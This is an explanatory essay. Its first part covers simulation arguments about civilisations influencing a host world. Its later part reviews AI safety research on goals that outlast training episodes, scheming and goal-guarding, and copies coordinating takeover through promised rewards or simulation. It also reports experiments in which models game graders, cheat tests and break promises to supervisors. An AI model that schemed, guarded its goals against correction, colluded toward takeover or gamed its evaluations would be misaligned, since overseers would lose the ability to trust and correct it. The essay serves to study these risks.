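Christiano thinks that even a mild concern could be enough. A civilisation could decide at random, with a 1% chance, to devote itself to influencing other universes. This would reduce its program's weight by only about 7 bits, because 1% is close to 1 in 128, or 1 in 2⁷.

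Cohen replies that agents with goals do whatever seems best overall each time. Someone who cares 99 times as much about one thing as another doesn't draw lots and serve the lesser cause one time in a hundred, and may never serve it at all. Christiano answers that drawing lots is just one option, and that a civilisation looking for the best way to gain influence should do at least that well. This assumes that the civilisation is already trying to gain influence, but Cohen also questions whether a mild concern would make it try.

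Whether a mild concern leads to action depends on what else the civilisation could do with its resources. Suppose it values a happy life in its own universe 99 times as much as one elsewhere, and a certain amount of energy supports a billion lives at home. It will use that energy elsewhere only if it expects to support more than 99 billion lives there. If its concern for additional lives at home never diminishes, and the same energy would always support fewer than 99 billion lives elsewhere, it will spend nothing on other universes.

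Xu's point about low priorities therefore holds only if the higher priorities can be fully met. A creature that wants every youngster in the valley fed can finish and turn to something else, but one that wants as many fed young as possible will never finish. In the bird survey, people offered little more to save 200,000 birds than to save 2,000. If a civilisation valued its own population like that, it would soon run out of things it badly wanted at home, and could then devote a lot of resources to the host world even if it cared only slightly about it. But by the same reasoning, it might do only a little for the host world before it lost interest there too.

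A minority might also act on its own. Cohen imagines that one person in a thousand wants to influence the world outside. He thinks the program's output would probably depend on the most complex features of their society, so this minority would have to change their society a lot, which the other 999 probably wouldn't allow. Christiano thinks they could do a lot with signals that take few resources, sent in a few well-chosen places. Whether a small minority is enough therefore depends partly on the physics of the simulated world.

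### What competition favours

A further objection is that agents that care about all possible universes would lose to agents that care only about their own universe. The first group would spend resources on universes from which they get nothing back, while the second could spend the same resources on growth and would eventually control everything nearby.

Competition would eliminate agents that spend resources too soon on those outside their universe. But a patient agent with wide concern would first gain control of its own universe, so that it had more to give later. Until then, it would behave just like an agent with narrow concern, and competition, like training, can't favour one of two values while both lead to the same behaviour. (Wide concern might still be a slight handicap if it took up time and attention.) Once one civilisation controls its universe, it has no rivals left, so generosity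 no longer puts it at a disadvantage.

A commenter on Xu's essay thinks evolved values are unsuited to the task. On this view, intelligent beings identify with what sets them apart from their neighbours, and their values are mainly directed against other members of their own species. The program that runs their universe is too short to specify those differences, so the most they could spread is some general form of life. For humans, this would be like spending the next billion years tricking whoever runs our universe into re-creating slime moulds after we're dead. If the inhabitants could influence the output more precisely, the commenter expects them to go to war over its content.

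Such values could evolve under the valley's selection rule. Adults there compete for the highest count, so each one gains when its neighbours' young go hungry. A liking for seeing those young hungry could spread just as a liking for fed young did, and it would give the creatures no reason to help children in the host world.

But the commenter underestimates how much the civilisation could pass on. If it can influence which program someone writes next, it can describe its members in as much detail as it likes. Xu adds that beings can care about what happens after they die, that they need to work out their plan only once, and that rival groups could bargain instead of fighting. Rivalry would not necessarily protect the people in the host world, and could make that world more attractive, because each group would want to take its resources before the others did.

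Competition between universes would favour civilisations that care about other universes. A civilisation that takes over another universe can use it to influence still others, whereas one that cares only about home never tries. Xu thinks this effect might be quite strong or might amount to nothing, because the penalty on program length grows so fast that controlling extra universes may add little. Even without this effect, only civilisations that had chosen to reach out, however rare, would influence someone using the Solomonoff prior. That person could easily misjudge what a typical civilisation cares about.

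### Wanting what the host world has

Dai (2018), in *Beyond astronomical waste*, considers the same situation from the viewpoint of people who might be in a simulation. He starts from total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total welfare. Our universe could support an enormous number of good lives, but other universes may have vastly more computing power, and ours may be a simulation run in one of them. A total utilitarian should therefore want to affect what happens in those universes.

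*Beyond Astronomical Waste* describes several ways the inhabitants of a simulation might affect the world outside it. They could exploit a flaw in the simulation's software or hardware, or in the psychology of the beings who run it. Those beings might also release them out of kindness, or because they wanted someone to talk to. Dai also lists acausal trade, in which parties who can't communicate strike a bargain by working out what each other would do. But people may not need to leave their own universe. If a computer in a richer universe accurately simulates us, our decisions determine what the simulated people do, and this can affect the world around the computer.

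A reader of the excerpt from Dai points out that the richer universe may matter most to us, but only if we value what happens there as much as what happens here. Total utilitarians do, because their theory counts every life equally wherever it is, but anyone else needs another reason to.

Dai wants a future superintelligence to decide whether looking for a way out is wise before anyone starts. He warns that philosophical mistakes could waste far more value than our own universe contains. In particular, we might not know how to value the strange beings and processes we found outside. This would be an ontological crisis, and, as Dai says, no experiment seems able to correct us there.

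A civilisation could also want the host world's computers without caring about anyone there. A valley creature that cares only about the valley's young might want the computers to run a larger valley, while one that cares about any young anywhere might want them to help children in the host world. Both would look for the same flaw in the software. We could tell the two apart by offering each the computers on condition that it use them only for host-world children, an offer the first creature would refuse.

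### Fear of the off switch

Hanson's party guests, who entertain their visitor to keep the simulation running, have a different motive. Hanson extends this to whole societies. If our descendants like to simulate histories that resemble their own, people should make their world look as though it will become rich. If some simulators enjoy playing a moral God, people should try to live in ways those simulators would praise. And if simulators tend to stop when too many inhabitants become sure they are simulated, people who want to live long might try to prevent that. (They shouldn't suppress the idea completely, because the real history presumably included people who talked about it.)

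People who followed this advice might think about their simulators every day, but most of what they did would lose its purpose in a sealed machine.

Fear of losing their own world could even keep a simulation's inhabitants from acting as Christiano describes. Cohen thinks that a civilisation that believes someone is using its program to make predictions should carry on as usual, because a false prediction would lead that person to discard the program. He expects far more of its members to support keeping their world running than to support ending it for an uncertain benefit elsewhere. Christiano replies that the same civilisation appears in many programs with different outputs, so its members needn't think of themselves as living in a single program that they could lose. A civilisation that wasn't sure of this would still need to care strongly about the host world to take the risk.

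### How widely can a finite mind care?

Some people who think every mathematically possible universe exists suggest that we care more about the simpler ones. Dai argues that because a human brain holds a finite amount of information, it can't spread its care across all those universes in a way too different from some version of the Solomonoff prior. He doesn't conclude that we ought to care in proportion to simplicity, and he thinks we may have, or should have, some other pattern of concern.

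Suppose a mind divides one unit of care among all the universes a program can run, and n bits are enough to describe the division. If universe i takes K(i) bits to describe, its share can't be more than roughly 2ⁿ × 2⁻ᴷ⁽ⁱ⁾. For a universe that takes 1,000 bits, the share is at most about 2⁻⁹⁹⁰ when n is 10, which is practically nothing. If n is somewhat more than 1,000, the mind can give that universe all its care.

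A human brain holds far more than 1,000 bits, but it is still finite. A finite mind can't care a great deal about most of the very complicated universes, but nothing about this limit requires it to care about any of them even a little. So a mind can give all its care to its own universe, or to one valley, and none to the world that runs the simulation.

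## Why might an AI system's goals reach beyond its training episodes?

Developers usually train an AI system in separate *episodes*, such as one game of chess, one conversation or one programming task. An episode is the stretch of activity over which they count reward before adjusting the system. Whatever happens after the episode is outside the environment in which the system was trained. A system that has learned to collect gold coins in a game might want coins only in the current episode, or it might want them forever. Wanting them forever is a *beyond-episode goal*, one that concerns what happens after or outside the episode.

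In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks where goals that reach beyond training episodes could come from. He worries about *scheming*, in which a system performs well in training as a way to get power later, for itself or for other AI systems. Scheming requires such goals, because a system that cared about nothing after the episode would have no use for power later. If standard methods produce a goal-directed system that is somewhat more capable than a human and understands its own situation, he estimates a probability of about 25% that it would be a schemer.

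### Where does an episode end?

Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The *intuitive episode* is whatever natural-looking unit the developers have chosen, such as a game of chess. The *incentivised episode* is the period after an action in which events can still affect how training adjusts the system for that action. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, no incentivised episode can be longer than six months. Similarly, evolution has run for only a few billion years, so it can't have favoured any creature for the effects of its actions a trillion years later, yet some people try to improve the world a trillion years from now.

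The two kinds of episode can differ. Imagine an agent that chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to whichever agent acts the next day, and whose developers call each day an episode. In 2020, Krueger and colleagues tried several simple learning methods on this problem. A basic one, which strengthens whatever actions brought reward that day, learned to take the point. Another, Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings, had mixed results. In the results that Carlsmith reprints, three of five Q-learning agents learned to take the point, but the other two gave the 10 points away almost 90% of the time.

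Keeping always earns an agent one more point that day than giving does. But suppose the agent gives for ten days in a row and then keeps for ten days. On nine of the giving days it receives 10 points from the previous day's gift, so it averages 9 points a day. On the first keeping day it receives 11 points, because of the last gift, and on each of the other nine it receives 1, so it averages 2. An agent that compares these averages will conclude that giving is better.

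The way developers choose between agents can also reward concern for later episodes. In another of Carlsmith's examples, 1,000 agents play 100 games of StarCraft each, and the developers keep whichever does best in the final game. If agents can do better in the last game by doing worse in earlier ones, this choice favours those that do, even if the developers thought of each game as a separate episode.

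The training of the agents that learned to give had unintentionally extended into the next day, so they did not have a value that spread beyond their training. To tell whether a goal goes further than training, we first need to know how far the effects of training extend.

### Goals without a time limit

A system has *situational awareness* when it understands what it is and how its developers train it. It can then play the *training game*, which means deliberately aiming for whatever gets rewarded in training. Carlsmith divides beyond-episode goals into those that arise because they would make a system play this game and those that arise for some other reason.

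In the more common story, goals that reach beyond the episode arise for some other reason. For example, a system might learn to collect coins before it knows that there are other episodes. At that stage, wanting coins forever leads to the same behavior as wanting coins now, so training may produce either goal. Later the system learns about its training and sees that it will get the most coins in the long run if its goal survives to the end of training, so it starts to play the training game. This kind of goal can also arise after the system understands its training. An AI scientist might know how its developers train it, for instance, but its curiosity might keep changing until it wants to understand as much of the universe as possible.

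Carlsmith's basic reason for expecting goals to reach beyond training episodes is that goals don't come with time limits by default. If developers give a system five minutes to solve a maths problem, it may still care afterwards whether anyone solves it. This resembles the argument that "only in this valley" takes extra bits to write, and it has the same weakness, since much depends on what the goal is about. For example, Carlsmith describes a system that cares whether its answer is honest. That goal has no time limit, but once the system has answered, it has no reason to care about what follows. A missing time limit widens a goal only if the goal's object can still exist, or happen again, after the episode.

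Systems may also measure time in their own units, such as words produced or steps in a simulated world, whereas an episode is a stretch of calendar time. A system could learn that it has 100 clicks to finish an errand, but how long those clicks take depends on how quickly the user replies and whether training pauses. Carlsmith thinks this mismatch makes goals more likely to extend past the end of an episode, because the system would have to respect a boundary that doesn't correspond to anything in its experience.

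Carlsmith also considers whether reflection could extend a system's goals. Training may at first produce a mix of habits and impulses that favour coins, which is enough to do well. If the system later tries to work out what it really wants, it may settle on getting as many coins as possible over all time. Something like this happened to some people who took up moral philosophy and came to care about the very distant future. He doesn't put much weight on the comparison. Many people never reflect in this way, and many who do still choose short-term goals.

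Training never directly encourages beyond-episode goals and sometimes discourages them, which is the main reason to doubt that they will arise on their own. Suppose a system has five minutes to solve a maths problem and spends the time writing a letter that urges humanity to solve it within a century. The letter may be the better way to get the problem solved eventually, but the system will receive a low reward, and training will make it less likely to write such letters.

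### What an offer can show

A small calculation shows how far this discouragement goes. Suppose a system tries to maximise R + λX, where R is its reward inside the episode, X is the amount of something outside it, and λ is how much it cares about each unit of X. If it can gain 1 unit of X by giving up 0.1 of R, it will do so if λ is greater than 0.1.

If training contains such offers, a system with a λ of 0.5 accepts them and loses 0.1 of reward each time, so training pushes λ down. Once λ is below 0.1, the system refuses the offers and gets the full reward, so the offers no longer push it down. If training contains no such offers, λ has no effect on reward and could have any value.

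More generally, training the system on offers of g units outside the episode in exchange for c units of reward inside it brings λ below c/g. Suppose that after training, someone offers the system 1,000 units outside for 1 unit of reward. It will accept if λ is greater than 0.001.

| Offers during training | Values of λ that training allows | Will it later give up 1 unit of reward for 1,000 outside? |
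|---|---|---|
| None | Any | Yes, if λ is above 0.001 |
| 1 unit outside for 0.1 of reward | Below 0.1 | Yes, if λ is between 0.001 and 0.1 |
| 1 unit outside for 0.0005 of reward | Below 0.0005 | No |

A system can refuse every offer in training and still care enough about the outside to accept a better one later. Developers can lower the limit on how much such a system could care by reducing the reward it must give up for outside gains, but then it also loses less reward for each wrong choice. If one episode in a hundred contains an offer that requires giving up 0.0005 of reward, a system that always accepts loses an average of 0.000005 per episode. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' argument about mazes also applies here, because training that stops slightly short of the best possible score can leave the wrong goal in place.

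Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about offers that appeal to a system's long-term goals, provided that developers make them before the system has situational awareness. For example, developers can let it choose between coins now and more coins later, then train it not to wait. Even without such offers, a system with long-term goals may waste effort on things that don't affect its reward.

Offers work less well on a system that understands them. For the system with a λ of 0.5, accepting an offer brings a gain of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 by its own standards. But suppose it expects to obtain 100 units outside after training, worth 50 to it, provided it still cares about them by then. It will refuse the offer if it thinks there is more than a 0.8% chance that accepting will lead the developers to remove that concern, because 0.8% of 50 is 0.4. It will then behave exactly like a system with a λ of zero. Researchers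 call this way of protecting its goals *goal-guarding*. It might not work, and Carlsmith thinks training could go on changing a system's goals while it behaves as the developers want.

### When training favours a wider goal

In the other story, training produces a beyond-episode goal because that goal makes the system play the training game. Carlsmith imagines a system that understands its training and has a short-term curiosity that sometimes lowers its reward. Training could correct this by weakening the curiosity or by extending it into the distant future. If the curiosity were extended, the system would want to get through training unchanged so it could satisfy that curiosity later, and it would start earning as much reward as it could.

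A system that wants coins forever before it knows about other episodes has a wide goal because training doesn't penalize that goal. But in the curiosity example, training favors the wide goal because it raises the system's reward.

It is hard for training to turn short-term curiosity into long-term curiosity. Engineers train most modern systems by *gradient descent*, which works out how reward would change if each number inside the network changed very slightly, then moves all the numbers a little in the direction that raises reward. So there must be a path from short-term to long-term curiosity on which every small step raises reward. If the system's curiosity grows to cover two hours instead of one, and the developers can still change the system during those two hours, it gains no reason to do what training rewards. Carlsmith gives the analogy of a man who mostly wants to spend the near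 future with his family. No tiny change to his brain would make him devote himself to the next million years.

Carlsmith doesn't rule the story out, because people are bad at judging what small steps can achieve. Many once thought, for example, that eyes couldn't have evolved gradually. He also describes an easier case, in which a long-term drive arises by chance among many others and training strengthens it because it happens to produce good performance. He would class that as a goal that arose on its own. This seems a more plausible way for a long-term goal to develop, since training only has to strengthen something that already works.

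If training could create any goal that gives a system a reason to perform well in training, the goal might be harmless. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a system wants its developers to get pay rises and performs well because that helps them. Its goal extends beyond the episode, but it has no interest in power.

### Longer tasks and larger ambitions

Developers increasingly want systems that can work on one task for a long time. If an episode lasts a month, training can correct a system that ignores the effects its actions have three weeks later. It can't correct a system for ignoring distant galaxies in the year five trillion, and it will give less reward to a system that neglects this month's work for the sake of those galaxies. Carlsmith says month-long episodes are no different from five-minute ones in this respect.

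He still suspects that longer episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely. A system that works for a month at a time gets used to thinking about distant consequences and becomes better at predicting them, so there are more of them that its goals could come to include. He also has a "very hazy" intuition that a system trained to care about the next year is more likely than one trained to care about the next five minutes to end up with goals that have no time limit, but he says it isn't clear how to justify this.

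Some tasks are too long to train on directly. A company that wants a system to maximise next year's profit can't wait thousands of years to see which actions worked. It can instead reward actions that its managers think will lead to profit. If this succeeds, the company will have deliberately given the system a beyond-episode goal. The system will pursue next year's profit even though no actual profit ever affected its reward.

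Carlsmith points out that the system might learn to care about the managers' opinions instead of profit, or might learn a long-term goal that the managers can't distinguish from the one they wanted. For example, they may be able to tell that a plan will make money in three years but not that it will also seriously harm other people. Waiting three years would reveal the harm, but then they couldn't train the system quickly. Carlsmith concludes that both long episodes and short ones that reward apparent long-term success make the goals behind scheming more likely.

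Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, uses the term *broadly scoped goals* for goals that apply over long periods, on large scales, to many kinds of task or in unfamiliar situations. He compares AI systems with ambitious humans. Our ancestors could hope to influence little more than their tribe, but some of their descendants have wanted to change the whole world.

Ambition may spread more easily than most human motives because what an ambitious person wants depends on what is available. Someone who wants more influence than her rivals will want even more when she discovers a larger world with more rivals, but someone who loves her own village won't love other villages just by learning they exist. Ambitious people are also the ones we hear about, so we may overestimate how far human goals usually extend. The comparison shows that goals formed in a small group can grow to cover the world, but it is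 weak evidence about how often they do.

### Whose reward?

A *reward-seeker* is an AI system that wants a high score or reward for its own sake. It resembles the valley creature that cares about the stored count, because it wants a number on a computer outside its task. How far its concern extends depends on which rewards it regards as its own.

*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* (2026) compares two kinds of reward-seeker. An on-episode reward-seeker wants only the reward that training will use to adjust its current actions. A beyond-episode reward-seeker wants reward for a larger self, such as every running copy of the same network. Systems might start out thinking of themselves as this larger self because the text they learn from usually presents an AI as a single being with one name, and because some developers also train their systems to have one stable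 character.

There is a little evidence that an AI system's goals can reach beyond its training episodes. Researchers built a system that cheated to get reward, then asked it to write instructions for a program that detects such cheating. It wrote deliberately weak instructions, although no one was going to use the detector on that episode. But the researchers had built this system specifically to show cheating, so we can't infer much from it about how often other systems would do the same.

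Training can reduce concern for other episodes when the episodes affect one another. In a method called confessions, a system does a task, and a separate episode rewards it for honestly explaining how it did the task. An on-episode reward-seeker that cheated will confess and collect the reward. A beyond-episode reward-seeker that cheated may hide it so that the developers don't fix the fault and later copies can exploit it too, but it then gets less reward for its confession. Similarly, when several copies of a system work on one program and each gets reward only for its own part, a copy that stops to help another will lose reward.

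These situations are like the offers in the λ calculation, with other episodes' reward as the thing outside. If episodes never affect one another, training contains no such offers, and concern for other copies can survive without deception. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* argues that episodes mostly don't affect one another in present training, but that this will probably change. Reward-seekers would then tend to either lose their concern for other episodes or learn to hide it. Losing it might take only a small change, since systems with and without this concern both want reward and differ mainly in what they count as themselves.

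For reward-seekers in the near future, the essay tentatively gives a probability of 55% to the on-episode kind, 25% to the beyond-episode kind that guards its goals, and 20% to the beyond-episode kind that doesn't. The last two add up to a 45% chance that a reward-seeker would care about episodes other than its own.

### Wanting whatever leads to survival

Experimenters who try to measure reward-seeking find that it is one of several motives that could explain the same good performance. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* offers a way to compare these motives. It starts from the principle that we should expect an AI system to have motives that lead to behaviour that increases those motives' influence.

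An AI system learning to write computer code might get a reward when its program passes the tests. The reward strengthens whatever in the system produced the program, which gives it more influence once developers deploy the system. That influence might then let the system bring about something else, such as a world with more paperclips. Any of these outcomes could be the system's goal, and each would give it a reason to write passing programs during training. But the goals differ greatly in scope. Passing the tests happens within the episode, gaining influence happens after it, and a goal of having more paperclips might extend millions of years into the future.

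A *fitness-seeker* wants to be selected, or wants something that leads closely to selection, such as reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from an organisation that works on AI safety, describes several kinds. The narrowest cares about the return on a single action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards discounted:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ is a number no greater than 1. If γ is 1 and the developers give a single reward at the end of the episode, the return for every action equals the reward for the whole episode. A system that cares only about its present action will then behave exactly like one that cares about the episode.

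An *honest test* can tell some of these systems apart. The developers truthfully offer a system a high reward for doing something harmful or useless, and the system knows that if it accepts, they will probably try to remove the motive that led it to accept.

| What the system wants | How far its concern extends | Likely response to an honest test it believes |
|---|---|---|
| A high return on its present action | One action | Accepts |
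| A high reward on the episode | One episode | Accepts |
| Influence once the developers put it to work | The period of use | Refuses, to avoid removal |
| Paperclips in the distant future | No limit | Refuses, so that it can pursue them later |

Testing may push developers towards systems with wider goals. If developers discard every system that accepts what a test offers, the remaining systems may have the motives the developers wanted, or they may care enough about the future to refuse. Redwood Research warns that repeatedly selecting against visible faults could produce the second kind of system.

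Some pressures favour narrower goals. A system that seeks reward for the sake of future paperclips does extra reasoning that makes no difference in training. That reasoning may disappear, leaving a system that simply wants reward, just as the best reward function in Singh and colleagues' experiment penalised thirst directly. On the other hand, many possible long-term goals would give a system a reason to perform well, while there are few kinds of fitness-seeking. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats such considerations as starting probabilities, which selection then changes, much as evidence changes a prior. It doesn't claim that training will find the motive that earns the most reward, since present systems stay close in many ways to what they learned from human text.

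*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a later post by the model's author, says the model leaves out how reflection and deliberation change a system's motives. This could matter a lot for how far its goals reach. Redwood Research points out that "reward" has no clear meaning in many situations a powerful system might consider, such as what to do with the stars, so the system might have to decide afresh what it wants. If it has a few long-term goals alongside its short-term ones, the long-term goals may prevail, because only they give it a reason to influence what it will want later.

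A long-term goal might also need to arise only once to spread. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes one copy of a system that acquires an ambitious goal during a difficult task and spreads it to other copies through shared notes or memory. A copy that cares only about its present reward has little reason to spread or protect that concern. Long-term goals could therefore become more common over time even if training rarely produces them, although this argument is speculative.

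### Rewards from far away

Even a system that cares only about its own reward might serve people or machines far outside its training. Redwood Research argues that anyone who can offer such a system reward can influence it, because it takes little to satisfy. This could happen in three ways.

An AI system's goals might reach beyond its training episodes because someone could contact it directly during one. For example, a copy of the system with the goal of taking over could leave a message in shared memory, promising other copies a high reward if they help. The promise would be credible if the takeover looked likely to succeed, because the copy could then easily provide the reward.

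The system might also respond to a reward that nobody has promised. Whoever ends up in power may look through old records and reward the systems that helped. A system that expects this has a reason to help whoever it thinks will win, even if the two have never communicated.

The third way, which some researchers call *anthropic capture*, is through simulation. Suppose a future victor runs 99 simulations of a moment when an AI system had to choose between obeying its developers and helping their rival. In the simulations, helping brings a reward of 1 and obeying brings nothing. In the one real case, the rewards are reversed. A reward-seeker that can't tell which case it is in would help, because it should expect a reward of 0.99 from helping and 0.01 from obeying.

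Such a system would act on beliefs about a host world, but it would care about the simulators only as a means to its own goals, just as Hanson's party guests care about their visitor.

### Would training remove the response?

An obvious objection is that training works against goals that reach beyond the episode. Suppose a system gives up reward in the current episode for the sake of a reward it might get later. The later reward doesn't count toward its score, so the system scores badly, and training weakens whatever led it to make that choice. After enough of this, the system should care only about the reward its actions bring in the current episode.

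Researchers often put this in terms of *causal decision theory*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that this theory judges a choice by what it would cause. In the philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker example, a driver finds you stranded in the desert and will take you to town only if he expects you to pay him when you arrive. Once you are in town, paying causes nothing that you want, so if you follow causal decision theory, you won't pay. A driver who can predict this will leave you in the desert.

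A promise of reward after a takeover has the same problem. Once the victors have power, they gain nothing by rewarding their helpers, so the helpers should doubt the promise. Redwood Research accepts that reinforcement learning should in theory favour systems that don't keep such promises. But it thinks this protection is fragile, because keeping the promise would require so little of the victors that even a slight regard for their helpers would be enough to make them do it.

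Carlsmith says that basic learning methods seem to behave like causal decision theorists because they don't reinforce yesterday's choices for making today better. But he isn't sure this holds for methods that adjust a system more when its reward is surprising, and Q-learning sometimes produced agents that gave points away.

Training also can't remove a response that doesn't lower reward during training. If two actions bring the same reward in the current episode, a system can choose the one that a distant benefactor would prefer without being corrected. Nor can training remove a response to an opportunity that never comes up in training. For example, a promise of reward after a takeover is believable only when a takeover looks possible, which may be long after most training is over. A system that already cares about later reward might also refuse distant offers during training to keep training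 from removing that concern.

Simulation is a harder case for the reply, because the system doesn't think it is giving up reward on the current episode. If it is in a simulation, helping the simulators raises its reward in that episode, so a system that follows causal decision theory will help if it thinks simulation is likely enough. Training would discourage this if it hurt performance on ordinary tasks, but simulators who wanted to influence a takeover could reward normal conduct everywhere except in the few situations that mattered to them. A system that expected this would still behave well in training.

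## What do experiments on AI systems show?

A system that pursues a high score behaves like one that pursues its developers' goals, as long as the score rewards what the developers want. Experimenters can tell the two apart by changing what the system believes about the score. Most recent experiments use large language models. Developers first train these models to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing (*pretraining*), then train them to hold conversations and solve problems, partly by reinforcement learning.

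### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, worked with OpenAI on an experiment of this kind. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever marks the model's work, such as a program that tests its code or another model that rates its answers. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

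A model may not treat claims in a prompt as true, so the experimenters changed its beliefs by training. They wrote fake research papers, news articles and textbooks, and trained two copies of the model on them as if they were part of pretraining. The documents were about list comprehensions and for-loops, two ways of writing the same step in the programming language Python. One copy learned that graders reward comprehensions and that OpenAI's leadership prefers for-loops, while the other learned the reverse.

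The documents have to set the two authorities against each other. If a model learned only that graders reward comprehensions and began to write more of them, it might be pleasing the grader. It might also have concluded that users like comprehensions, or the documents might just have brought them to mind. The *grader gap* is how often the first copy uses comprehensions minus how often the second does. Here is how four imaginary models would score:

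| How the model chooses | Comprehensions when only the grader wants them | Comprehensions when only the leadership wants them | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the grader | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Always follows the leadership | 0% | 100% | −100 points |
| Likes comprehensions whatever anyone wants | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Follows the grader three times in four, and otherwise the leadership | 75% | 25% | 50 points |

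Højmark and colleagues measured this gap in several checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies saved at successive stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on. When the documents instead set users, the leadership and an invented European regulation against one another, the gaps stayed fairly small. Reinforcement learning apparently made the model more responsive to graders in particular, rather than more obedient in general.

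A follow-up experiment tested more serious behavior than coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could finish its task only by using it. According to 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), a Chinese press report, a late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed graders reward finishing the task, and 9% if it believed they reward honesty. The difference was small for an early checkpoint.

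To check the measure, the experimenters trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to flatter the user, one the grader and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy showed the largest gap in favour of the authority it had learned to flatter. They also tested a version that Redwood Research had trained to *reward-hack*, meaning to get reward without doing the task as intended. Its gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second reward-hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less.

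### What the grader gap leaves open

A model that cares about a grader's verdict resembles the valley creature that cares about the stored count, because the grader is part of the host world of the exercises it marks. But the verdict affected every update during reinforcement learning, so this is not an example of a value extending to something that played no part in training.

The model also may not care about the verdict for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that a model might please the grader to avoid modification or to gain influence later. A further experiment could test this by changing what the model believes about the grader's power. If the model stopped pleasing graders once it believed they could no longer affect its future, its concern for the verdict would look instrumental.

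One weakness of this method is that experimenters draw conclusions about a model from the behaviour of altered copies. The fake documents describe what various authorities want but never show a model obeying them, so they are less likely to change behaviour by accident. Still, nobody compared the altered copies with the originals across a wide range of unrelated prompts. Models can also draw strange conclusions from such documents. When Kimi K2.5 learned that its developers would remove some of its abilities if it scored too well on a test, it sometimes concluded that they had already done so, and did badly because it thought it wasn't capable enough.

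*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically marked tasks. It did not reproduce the main result. This suggests that reinforcement learning with automatic marking isn't always enough to make a model concerned with graders, but it doesn't refute the original finding, because this was a course project and Olmo's training differs from o3's.

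### Pleasing graders in new ways

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes an experiment that bears on how far a model's concern for ratings extends. It used 52 invented flaws in reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was that reward models give high marks to any recipe containing chocolate, even one for an omelette. The experimenters taught Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, that all 52 flaws were real, then trained it to exploit some of them.

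The model went on to exploit other flaws in reward models that nobody had trained it to exploit. All that connected these tricks was that the model had learned reward models rate them highly. So it had acquired a general tendency to do whatever it predicted would get a high rating, not just a habit of adding chocolate to recipes. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have since released a public version of a model that exploits such flaws and conceals that it does so, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

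The model's conduct had spread, but its goal was still a high rating. Similarly, if a valley creature wanted a higher count, had always raised it by sharing food, and then found another way to raise it, its conduct would spread while its goal stayed the same.

The experimenters built that model to seek ratings, but some ordinary models appear to do so as well. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 knew during training that the published answer to a problem was wrong, but suspected that the answer key contained it anyway. The model reasoned that an honest answer would score lower than the expected one. N8 Programs reports that in such cases the model sometimes knowingly pursues the score and gives elaborate justifications for doing so.

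*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small test that points in the same direction. The test offers a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 may have been aiming for a good score and inferred that the test measured cheating, or the line may have served as a reminder not to cheat. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

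How often models game their scores also depends heavily on who is measuring. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates from the security company Gray Swan ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan's rate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 4.1%, but the model cheated about 30% of the time on a benchmark that peralice's group was developing. A single rate is therefore a poor basis for inferring how much a model values high scores.

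### Future selves and other models

Some models reason about things beyond the current episode. thezvi's *Misaligned!* quotes Apollo Research's account of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. In one or two of every thousand runs, GLM-5.3 reasoned that its present actions might become training data and so affect its future behavior. It also considered what kind of agent to be. The tests didn't ask for this reasoning or mention training.

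According to N8 Programs, GLM-5.3's reasoning expressed concern that "dishonest hacks could poison training data" and treated it as important that training not reinforce resistance to shutdown. If this reasoning guides the model's choices, those choices depend partly on a goal that extends beyond the current episode. Researchers usually worry about goal-guarding in models with bad goals, but GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting good ones. Its reasoning also closely resembled the writing of AI safety researchers, including a reference to the probability of doom, so it may have been repeating their concerns without sharing them.

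In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested whether models help one another. They put five models into seven settings with other AI models. In one, the model supervised an assistant that expressed distress. In another, the model designed experiments on other models and could include protections for them, such as a way to leave the conversation. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most likely to comfort the assistant and to add the protections.

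Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both showed more regard for models from their own family than for others. The research on moral circles found that people similarly favor their own group. Opus 4.8 also helped more when doing so required less sacrifice, when the other model was larger, and when that model expressed more distress.

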